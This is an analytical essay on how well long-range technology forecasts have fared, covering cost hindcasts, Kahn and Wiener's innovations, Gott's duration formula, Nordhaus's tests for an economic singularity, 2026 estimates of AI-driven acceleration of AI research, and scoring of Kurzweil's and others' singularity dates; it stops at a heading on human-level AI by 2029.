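An expert may know about a new factory or a coming shortage that past costs don't reflect. If experts can use such knowledge well, their ranges should be narrower than a formula's and still contain the outcome as often as the experts claim.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested two kinds of cost forecast for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. Experts had given the first kind in structured interviews and surveys. The second kind was what four versions of Wright's and Moore's laws would have predicted from the data available at various past dates. The longest forecasts looked ten years ahead.

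The extrapolations' ranges, which ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile, contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. CMCC, a research centre that took part, reports in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the extrapolations also had the more accurate median for five of the six technologies. The experts' ranges were generally too narrow, and when Meng and colleagues compared new forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were again usually narrower than those of the extrapolations.

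But both methods were too pessimistic about five of the six technologies, with median forecasts higher than the actual 2019 costs. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is a structural change across the energy sector, driven by government policies and by social and market forces. If so, the six technologies are not six independent tests, because one common change could have caused most of the misses. Such a change could also make a forecaster's errors accumulate in the same direction, which a range calculated separately for each technology would not show.

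The direction of the error can't be assumed either. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, progress was, if anything, slightly slower than forecast at horizons of more than 11 years. They also report that experts' forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Nuclear power had powerful supporters who stood to benefit from low estimates, a conflict of interest that forecasting by formula at least avoids.

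Wind power costs, by contrast, fell far faster than experts had expected in a 2015 survey. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* describes a 2020 follow-up, with forecasts lowered accordingly, and concludes that future costs remain considerably uncertain.

Experts may be more useful if forecasters ask them about a technology's characteristics. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, a 2026 study, describes a method published in 2024 by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much it had to be customised for each site, then used the answers to estimate how quickly costs would fall with production. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83 to 100 percent of actual costs. This is encouraging, but all three technologies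 already had well-known histories, so the test was easier than forecasting a new one.

The longest of these comparisons covers only ten years, so they are little help in judging which approach is better over 30. They are, however, a reason not to narrow an error range based on an expert's confidence in the trend.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Hindcasts test whether a cost followed its trend, but most people who publish forecasts want to predict an event, such as the arrival of a new kind of machine. Several researchers have checked how such forecasts turned out.

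In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) had eight experts rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters were thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

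About 45 percent of the forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's main list were judged correct. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, compares this with their remark that they would probably agree with about 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. The remark is ambiguous, but they also described a second list of "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which corresponds to probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. The innovations on the main list must then have had probabilities above 83 percent, so Muehlhauser seems right to call Kahn and Wiener hugely overconfident.

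Albright did not reword the forecasts, and the judges disagreed most about the vaguest ones. The scale also combined whether a forecast came true with whether it was impressive, so a judge who thought a correct forecast was too obvious had no suitable rating for it. The 45 percent figure is therefore rough, but no plausible re-scoring of the forecasts of human hibernation or mining with nuclear explosives would bring it close to 90 percent.

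About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications were accurate, but fewer than half of those in the other fields were. Albright suggested that forecasters in 1967 could already see computers and communications getting steadily cheaper and more capable. This gives some support to extrapolation, although the successful forecasts were undemanding. "Pervasive business use of computers", for example, would have come true even if progress had been half or twice as fast.

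*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, a 2017 study of breakthroughs picked by *MIT Technology Review*, found that the magazine's forecasts were poor and attributed this to its likely focus on scientific discoveries. The study suggested watching for technologies that improve rapidly over many years, as computer chips did.

### Getting the date right

The innovations Kahn and Wiener forecast could arrive at any time before 2001. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) set a stricter test in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* by looking at forecasts of when something would happen. Of the nine features they examined in each forecast, only the method and the number of years ahead made a statistically significant difference to accuracy.

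*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) summarises the results of Fye and colleagues, who counted a forecast as a success if its timing was off by no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2015, for example, could be up to four and a half years early or late. By this standard, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of those for 11 years or more. The longer-range forecasts failed more often even though they were allowed larger errors.

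Random variation in trends alone would probably not produce such a low figure. For a quantity that grows by 20 percent a year, with 15 years of data, 16 percent noise and correlated shocks, Farmer and Lafond's formula implies that a forecast of when it will reach a given level 15 years ahead should fall within Fye and colleagues' window about half the time. Fye and colleagues scored forecasts of events made by many methods, including expert opinion, so much of the difference may come from inferring events from trends.

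New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes the 2012 report for the US Department of Defense in which co-author Carie Mullins presented the research. The report found that quantitative trend methods were better than opinion for predicting when something would happen. Fye and colleagues also found that events were as likely to come earlier than forecast as later, and that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though their data could not explain why.

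Analysts had to interpret many forecasts before scoring them, especially those from government documents. Mullins's report warned against forecasts that lacked dates, measurable quantities or testable events. An analyst who makes a vague forecast precise is partly writing it, and knowing what happened may change what they write.

### Military forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti's own study gave a much more favourable result. They collected 81 forecasts of what military technology would be available by 2020 from works published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists independently scored the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four scoring each one. The average score was 0.76.

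Kott and Perconti left out the vaguest forecasts, such as one about a "growing role of information", and reworded other vague ones. They also removed qualifications, so they scored a forecast that a technology might be available if research went well as a statement that it would be available. This made the forecasts easier to judge but discarded the only statements of how confident the forecasters were. When the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti gave more weight to the scores of those who knew the field best.

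Their standard for success was also generous. They counted a technology as a success if any technologically advanced country had built and qualified a working system, a company offered it for sale, or any military was using it experimentally. That is reasonable for an army that wants to know what it might face, but it helps explain why their result is so far from 14 percent. They counted a system that appeared in 2005 as a success for 2020, whereas Fye and colleagues would have counted a forecast that it would arrive in 2020 as a failure. Forecasts of the date of a technological singularity need the stricter test, because the date is their main claim.

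As in the other two archives, forecasts about information technology scored higher than the rest. Forecasts about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti say that they did not examine the opposite error, technologies that appeared but that no one on the list had predicted.

### Beyond 20 years

Few studies cover forecasts of more than 20 years. Kott and Perconti note that Fye and colleagues removed such forecasts as outliers, so the figure of 14 percent covers only 11 to 20 years. Besides Albright's study and their own, Kott and Perconti mention one from 1981 in which experts judged whether each of 18 developments in mental health care would happen over the next 30 years. Thirteen of the 18 judgements were right, a result that coin tosses would match or beat about one time in 20.

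The three archives together contain 199 forecasts. Almost all are statements that something will or won't exist by a certain year, without a numerical probability, so a reader can count the successes but can't check whether anyone's error ranges were wide enough.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for better evidence about forecasts of ten years or more and found little to learn from. Many of the forecasts were too imprecise to judge. One from 1964, for example, was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate "reliable" meant. Others were precise, but nobody had collected the data needed to check them. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and many had little reason to try hard because nobody planned to score their forecasts.

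Muehlhauser also notes that a success rate means little without something to compare it with. A forecaster can score well by choosing easy questions, so a fair test would compare the forecast with a simple method, such as continuing the existing trend. Fye and colleagues made comparisons with random guessing, but these did not convince Muehlhauser. Some precise forecasts did well, including a 1980 forecast of 6.35 billion people in the world in 2000, which was about 3 percent above the current estimate. But everyone over 20 in 2000 was already alive in 1980, which makes population much easier to forecast over 20 years than most technologies.

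Open Philanthropy paid for a follow-up study by Mullins that concentrated on long-range forecasts. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Open Philanthropy's version of Muehlhauser's article with its notes, explains that the study treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. This led to odd judgments of forecasts that were meant differently, and Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

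Better data may come from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts carefully worded questions about politics and economics and recorded the probabilities they gave. Some questions were about outcomes 25 years ahead, and the last of these were due to resolve by 2026. Tetlock and colleagues published further results in 2023. The experts were predicting elections, wars and growth rates, so their record is only a rough guide to the errors to expect from a curve fitted to technology data.

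Few forecasts that extend a curve by 30 or 40 years have come due, so a forecaster looking that far ahead has to extrapolate the errors as well as the trend. Farmer and Lafond's formula is the best-tested way to do that, but its estimate of the error is a minimum, because it does not account for a change in the type of curve or a mistake about what will happen when the curve reaches its threshold.

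## Whether a known cause supports the trend

A forecaster also has to estimate the chance that the trend will break. People who expect a trend to last usually cite either its long history or a known cause that they expect to persist.

### The argument from duration

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott turned the argument from duration into a formula. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) retells how it began with his visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. Gott assumed that there was nothing special about the moment of his visit, which gave a 50 percent chance that he had come during the middle half of the Wall's life. If a quarter of that life had passed, the Wall would stand for another 24 years, and if three quarters had passed, it would stand for another two years and eight months. The Wall came down 20 years after his visit, within those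 limits.

The same reasoning applies to a trend that has lasted n years. It will last at least m more years if the present falls within the first n/(n + m) of its whole life. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in that life, then:

chance of lasting at least m more years = n / (n + m)

By Gott's argument, a trend that has held for 40 years has a two-in-three chance of holding for at least 20 more, and an even chance of holding for at least 40 more. Gott published the argument in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), which estimated with 95 percent confidence that our species' total lifespan will be between 0.2 million and 8 million years.

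*Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) reports several tests of a formula that uses something's present age to predict how much longer it will last. The 95 percent range runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times that age. Of the 44 plays and musicals open in New York on the day Gott's 1993 paper came out, 40 had closed, all within their predicted ranges. Of the 313 national leaders in power that day, the formula was right about 295 and wrong about 17, with one case undecided.

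The physicist Carlton Caves accepts that the formula works for a large mixed group seen at a random moment. But in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he shows that this doesn't justify using it on a single case whose age is known, because the chance of lasting longer then depends on how long things of that kind usually last. For example, the formula gives an 80-year-old person an even chance of living another 80 years. It is correct for a known age only if the chance of lasting at least T years is proportional to 1/T, which means that no lifespan is typical. Caves would use it only when a phenomenon has no identifiable time scale.

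The tests on plays and leaders don't address this objection, because they measure the formula's accuracy across the whole group. Gott agrees that nobody should apply the formula only to the youngest or oldest members of a group, and that records of similar cases can give narrower ranges. Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days in May 1993, so the formula gave him between 3 and 4,953 more days. Gott's calculation from the constitutional rules and the fates of earlier presidents gave him between 226 and 2,796 more days, and he left office 2,795 days later.

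Forecasters also seldom encounter a trend at a random moment. Gott would not use his formula at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin. People tend to extrapolate a trend when it has become unusually fast or famous, which may be near its end.

The starting date of a trend is often debatable too. The 1960 population paper assumed that world population had followed one hyperbola since the time of Christ. On that assumption, the formula would have given the trend a 97 percent chance in 1960 of lasting until 2026, and about one chance in 200 of failing within ten years. Growth began to slow around 1970. Counting from the break that Yakovenko found around 1693 would have lowered the chance of reaching 2026 to 80 percent.

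The formula is still useful as a rough default when nothing else is known. A forecaster who extends a 40-year trend for 20 more years should start from about a one-in-three chance that it will break, and needs a reason to use a lower figure.

### Moore's law and its inputs

A known mechanism can give a forecaster reason to expect a trend to continue. The forecaster can then name the inputs that drive the trend, estimate when they will run out, and check for other effects the mechanism should produce.

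Moore's law originally described the growth in the number of components on a computer chip. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that this number was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years. No law of physics required this. From the 1990s, the chip industry published roadmaps that set out what each generation of chips would need and when. The makers of chips, materials and manufacturing equipment could all plan for the same date, knowing the others were doing so too.

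Sustaining the trend also took more and more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping chip density doubling on schedule took about 18 times as much research effort by 2014 as in the early 1970s. At that rate the required effort doubles about every ten years, so after another 40 years of Moore's law it would be roughly 15 times the 2014 level. Research effort can't indefinitely grow faster than the economy that funds it.

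In 2015, research figures suggested that Moore's law was becoming less secure, because each doubling required more research than the last. A forecaster who looked only at the trend's 50-year duration would have thought it safer than ever. The industry ended its international roadmap in 2016.

A forecaster has to be clear about which trend a mechanism supports. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, reports that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014. Individual chips may have improved more slowly in the last decade of that period, but parallel chips and better software seem to have made up the difference for many uses. The limits on chip density therefore did not determine how far computing could improve.

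### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, used a mechanism this way. He asked what would have to be true for fast-improving computers to make the whole economy grow explosively, then looked for signs of those conditions in American data. The final version of his paper appeared as Nordhaus (2021) in *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*, but the results below are from the 2017 version.

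Cheap computing alone doesn't make everything else grow, because people can't eat electronic output and most production still needs labour, energy and materials. What matters is how easily information can replace these other inputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent. In Nordhaus's model, output comes from labour and "information capital", such as computers and software:

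growth of output = α × (h + growth of capital) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

Here h is the yearly improvement in information capital, and α is the share of income that goes to capital. If the elasticity is below 1, α shrinks towards zero, and improvements in computing eventually stop mattering. If the elasticity is exactly 1, α stays constant and growth settles at a steady rate. If the elasticity is above 1, α rises towards 1. The economy then consists almost entirely of information capital producing more information capital, and its growth rate rises without limit.

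Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant labour force, a constant h of 10 percent and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth became explosive after about 70 years. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post on an earlier draft, points out that the economy accelerates without any increase in the rate of innovation. A forecaster watching only the pace of computer improvement would get no warning.

Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth above 20 percent a year and tested for six signs of its approach.

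| Sign | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, and impossible to tell apart from it reliably | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeding up | Peaked in the 1950s; only 1.0 percent a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 100 years away |
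| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Fell slowly from 1960, then roughly level | Negative |
| Information capital a growing share of all capital | Growing, though the share of computers themselves had recently fallen | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
| Hidden productivity gains outside the computer industry | No broad acceleration | Negative |

Nordhaus used the sixth test to answer an objection from Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. Nordhaus argued that if businesses were getting much better computers than the statistics recorded, the industries using them should have shown unexplained gains in productivity.

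He also checked whether consumers were shifting spending towards the goods whose prices fell fastest, which could raise growth even without a singularity. Across 89 categories of spending since 1929, they shifted away from those goods, which lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

These tests are good evidence that the American economy was not close to explosive growth in the mid-2010s, but much weaker evidence about when it might be. The forum post *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* presents them as ruling out a singularity before 2100, but that date comes from extrapolating a single trend. Nordhaus extended the rise in capital's share since 2000 until the share reached 80 percent, some 85 years later. At the slower rate he found since 1990, about 0.2 percentage points a year, reaching 80 percent would take about 200 years. But in the model the share rises faster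 as growth picks up, so a straight-line extrapolation probably overstates the time needed.

The data also end by 2015, before the present generation of AI systems, so the tests need repeating with figures from the 2020s. Nordhaus modelled computers replacing other inputs across the economy, but AI might instead speed up research on AI. That change would appear first inside a few companies, long before it affected national income, so even up-to-date figures could miss its early stages.

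### When AI speeds up AI research

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) gives a simple version of this second mechanism. In the model, AI grows exponentially while humans design it, because its growth rate depends on human intelligence, which is constant. Once AI is better than humans at designing AI, its growth rate depends on its own level, and growth becomes hyperbolic.

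Kendiukhov illustrates this with an example in which processor speed doubles every 18 months and humans start with a 100-fold advantage over AI. AI catches up in about ten years. The growth rate at that point is 0.46 a year, so the critical date comes 1/0.46, or 2.2, years later. The example relies on a doubtful comparison between processor speed and intelligence, and Kendiukhov presents it only as an illustration.

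The model is more useful for showing the limits of past data. If the growth rate depends on the logarithm of AI's level instead, growth is still faster than exponential, but AI's level never becomes infinite. Either version can match the exponential growth seen while humans do the designing, so data from that period can't show what will happen once that changes. Kendiukhov suggests watching for growth to speed up gradually beforehand, as AI begins to help.

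METR looked for such a change at Anthropic, where a small team spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describe how much the figure varies.

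| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's combined benchmark score, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same score under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise the team |

The 95 percent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the other assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the range from 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to the uncertainty. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look larger than it was. Members of the team did not all agree.

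METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Epoch AI had earlier attributed the acceleration in its own data to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new type of model might raise the rate once, whereas growing help from AI should keep raising it.

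Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team found most informative. The stated aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to verify. Anthropic also withheld the evidence for attributing the acceleration to AI, so accepting that figure depends heavily on trusting METR.

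Anthropic's reports give some support. In its public risk report in August, the company described a speed-up "not yet by a factor of 2". By Brinsa's account, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

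### From a doubled rate to new dates

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, used METR's assessment to make new forecasts within a week. They took AI's contribution to be a 1.7-fold speed-up, close to 2 to the power of 0.8. They then estimated when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

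| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that AI automates at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending the gain in research speed per point of benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Their earlier model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

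All of them now expect this to happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, had given it a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029.

Several of the methods use data from the same company over much the same period, so they aren't independent checks, even though their dates look consistent. The first four also extrapolate short trends. The February 2027 date comes from a model that had performed badly. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the probability it produced for a speed-up this large by November 2026 was less than 4 percent. Keeping only the runs that reached 1.7 selects the fastest versions of that model without showing why it was wrong, and the group says it reached no strong conclusion about why. Also requiring the speed-up to be only 1.2 in May moved the date later.

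The result also depends on which value in METR's range is correct. If overall progress is 1.3 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI's contribution is a speed-up of about 1.2. That would fall within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

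### What could hold the rate down

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster Anthropic's staff would have to work to double the overall rate of progress. Progress comes from growth in training compute as well as from the better algorithms that researchers develop. If compute normally supplies between a third and a half of progress and grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate.

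Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. Multiplying this rate by 2.5 to 3 without extra compute therefore takes about six to nine times as much labour. Cotra allows a wider range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

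Cotra reads this as a sign of how much AI is already helping, and warns that the gains could compound rapidly. But by the same arithmetic, a tenfold gain in labour only doubles the rate of progress. To double it again, algorithms would have to improve 5.5 to 7 times as fast as they originally did. That would take 30 to 49 times the original labour, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. Progress will slow down again unless AI's help keeps growing.

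Research labor could well keep growing, because a company can add copies of a model far faster than it can hire people, and each new model may be a better researcher than the last. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This is close to Cotra's figure, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Also, a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the computers to run it.

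Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That counts against an imminent slowdown, though Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The finding also covers only one year, so it doesn't support a forecast for 2035.

A forecaster who believes in this mechanism can use it to make an interim prediction. If help from AI is the main cause, the pace at Anthropic should be well above twice the old rate by late 2027, even if compute grows no faster. If the pace is still about double, either the original jump had another cause or other factors are slowing progress about as much as AI is speeding it up.

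### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast can also help cause the trend it predicts, as Moore's law did when chip companies used it as a target. Its long success is therefore weaker evidence for extrapolation in general, because most trends have no industry organised around keeping them going. A target also sustains a trend only while people can afford to meet it.

Warnings can have the opposite effect. Lifland and colleagues make their dates conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown, but they published them partly to argue for one. Anthropic's safety policy gives forecasts a formal role. Cotra explains that the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest earlier rate. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold because of what it expected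 from future models. If such a policy leads a company to slow down, an otherwise accurate forecast could prevent the outcome it describes.

Forecasters whose predicted disaster fails to arrive can claim to have averted it, but the claim needs evidence. The fall in birth rates after the 1960 population paper, for example, doesn't show that governments or parents were responding to it. A forecaster can avoid the problem by publishing in advance both the probability of the event if nobody intervenes and the probability that somebody will. Readers can then check whether the intervention happened and whether the trend continued as forecast until it did.

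### Damping trends and checking their causes

Forecasting researchers have found a simple way to allow for fading causes. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, proposed extending a trend but shrinking it a little at each step:

forecast after m years = present level + b × (φ + φ^2 + … + φ^m)

Here b is the latest yearly change and φ is a number between 0 and 1. If φ is 1, the trend continues in full. In a test on 1,001 economic and demographic series, the method was more accurate than extending a straight line, particularly for the longest forecasts, which looked only a few years ahead.

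Over decades, a forecast depends heavily on the damping constant, which, like the ceiling of an S-curve, is hard to estimate from early data. If the formula is applied to the logarithm of a quantity that doubles every year, with φ at 0.9, the quantity grows 58-fold in ten years instead of 1,024-fold, and can never grow by more than a factor of 512. With φ at 0.98, it grows about 500-fold in ten years, and the limit is a factor of over 500 trillion. A few years of noisy data can't reliably distinguish between these two values of φ. Damping can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. METR's seven-month doubling time for the task time horizon was already too slow, and damping would have made the error larger.

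Armstrong and Collopy (1993), in *Causal Forces*, suggested first asking whether known causes should make a series rise or fall. If a series has been rising but the causes should make it fall, they advised ignoring the trend and forecasting no change. When they tested this on series where the trend and the causes conflicted, ignoring the trend reduced the typical error of long-range forecasts (about six years ahead) by around 40 percent.

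Their rule works best when people agree about the causes. Help from AI speeds up AI research, while harder ideas and limited compute for experiments slow it down. Whether the pace rises or falls depends on which is stronger, and much of the evidence on that is in the part of METR's assessment that Anthropic redacted.

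## How the singularity dates published in the early 2000s have fared

Between 2000 and 2005, several writers used long-run trends to predict when a technological singularity would come, and one used them to predict the end of rapid innovation. Some of their dates have passed. Others are decades away, but the curves behind them imply values for the years since publication, which we can compare with what happened.

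### Rules for scoring

To be judged, a forecast needs a date, a threshold for what must have happened by then, and a judge other than the forecaster. Most singularity forecasts lack these, but Kurzweil met the conditions at least once, in 2002, when he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges exchange typed messages with a computer and several people, and try to tell which is the computer. The bet's written rules call for three judges and two-hour interviews.

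If the predicted date is still ahead, only the interim predictions can be scored. A bad miss is strong evidence against the curve, but a hit is weaker evidence for it because rival curves often give similar predictions for the first few decades.

A forecast with an escape clause should include the probability that the clause will apply. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI an 80 percent chance of arriving by some date "unless governments stop it", and there is a 40 percent chance that they will. The overall chance is then 48 percent. A forecaster who leaves out the 40 percent can take credit if the forecast succeeds and use the clause as an excuse if it fails.

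People also tend to forget dates that failed. Moravec and Kurzweil both extrapolated computing power, but Moravec's date of 2010 gets much less attention today than Kurzweil's 2029. Lists compiled before the outcomes were known, such as Sandberg's 2010 survey of singularity models, give a fairer sample. Even that survey probably over-represents forecasts whose dates had not yet passed.

### Where the dates stand

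In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised May 2000), Hanson expected the world economy to switch to a much faster kind of growth. Kurzweil extrapolated the price of computing in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Huebner predicted that innovation per person would fall to the level of the Dark Ages. Sandberg also lists the astronomer Gerald Hawkins, who in 2002 fitted an equation to five "mindsteps", or fundamental shifts in human thinking.

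The table lists these dates alongside the milestone and population forecasts from the same years. A double exponential is an exponential whose growth rate also grows exponentially.

| Forecast | Series and curve | Date | Interim prediction | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's comparison curve | World output, hyperbola | Infinite in 2004 | None needed | Missed |
| Kurzweil, hardware | Computing per $1,000, double exponential | One human brain around 2023 | Brain-scale supercomputer by 2010 | Missed |
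| Kurzweil, AI | The same curve, plus an argument about software | Human-level AI in 2029, singularity in 2045 | The hardware dates above | Pending |
| Hanson's growth modes | World output, combined exponentials | New mode within a century | Output up 2.7-fold from 2000 to 2019 | Pending; output only doubled |
| Johansen and Sornette | World population, log-periodic | 2052, give or take ten years | 13 to 15 billion people in 2025 | Pending; population was 8.2 billion |
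| Huebner | Innovations per person, bell curve | Below the Dark Ages rate in 2024 | 90 percent of technology's limit in 2018 | Cannot be scored on his series, which ends in 2003 |
| Panov | Milestones, shrinking gaps | 2004 | None | Cannot be scored; no event specified |
| Modis | Milestones, logistic | Next milestone in 2033 | None | Cannot be scored; no rule for milestones |
| Hawkins | Five mindsteps, shrinking gaps | 2053 | A mindstep around 2021 | Cannot be scored; no rule for mindsteps |

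The hyperbola for world output missed most clearly, though it was hardly a forecast. Hanson included it to show that it fitted much worse than a sum of exponentials, with an average error of 10 percent against 1.8 percent. Korotayev and two colleagues later used output figures that stopped in 1973 and got almost the same date, with the world economy becoming infinite on 23 July 2005. They published this in 2006, as a companion to the doomsday equation for population, so they already knew it had failed. World output grew steadily through both dates.

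### A human brain for $1,000

Kurzweil's hardware forecast has a date and a number, so it is much easier to judge. He put the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. He then fitted a curve to 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, with prices adjusted for inflation:

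calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The curve gives about 2.5 billion for 2000, when it doubles about every 14 months. By 2023 it doubles every 11 months, and late that year it passes 2 × 10^16, the original estimate of the brain's capacity. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book, halves that estimate to 10^16 but keeps the date of 2023. With the curve doubling so quickly, it reaches the lower threshold less than a year earlier.

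Kurzweil also gave an earlier date in the 2001 essay, writing that personal computers would match the brain by around 2020. A timeline of his predictions in Computerwoche has $1,000 buying 10^16 calculations per second in that year, but his own equation gives only about a tenth of that. A supporter could have chosen either date afterwards, but 2023 is the fairer one to test because it follows from the curve.

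The best consumer hardware of the time was Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090 graphics card, which went on sale in October 2022 for $1,599, a little over $900 in 2000 dollars. That price did not include the rest of the computer. The card's speed depends on how many binary digits (bits) it uses for each number. Calculations with 32 bits are accurate to about seven decimal digits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, but that is often enough to run a neural network.

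| Precision | Calculations per second | Year in which Kurzweil's curve reached that level | Shortfall from 2 × 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 8.3 × 10^13 | 2016 | 240-fold |
| 4-bit | 1.3 × 10^15 | 2020 | 15-fold |

Using the lower estimate of the brain's capacity halves both shortfalls. There is a case for judging Kurzweil by the more favourable row, because he explains in his essay that the figures from 2000 onwards assume the simple calculations that neural networks need, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. But the equation has no jump in 2000 to reflect that saving. It reaches the brain's capacity in 2023 by continuing the smooth trend of twentieth-century machines, which did ordinary arithmetic. Nvidia also counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so the shortfalls double if each connection in the brain needs both.

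The gap has been widening. The RTX 4090's successor, the RTX 5090, came out in January 2025 at $1,999, or nearly $1,100 in 2000 dollars. It was about 27 percent faster at both levels of precision. Over the 27 months between the two releases, Kurzweil's curve rose more than fivefold. Computing power per dollar was therefore improving much more slowly than the equation required, not just following the same path a few years late.

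The forecast for supercomputers was more accurate. Kurzweil expected one to match the brain by 2010. A machine reached the lower threshold in late 2011, and China's Tianhe-2 reached his original threshold in 2013, with 34 × 10^15 calculations per second. Both machines used 64-bit arithmetic, which is a harder test than he had set. A miss of one to three years is a good result for a technology forecast made nine years ahead. His forecast for IBM's Blue Gene was less accurate. He said it would provide 10^15 calculations per second by 2005, but it reached about a quarter of that, and no machine reached 10^15 until 2008.

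### Human-level AI by 2029

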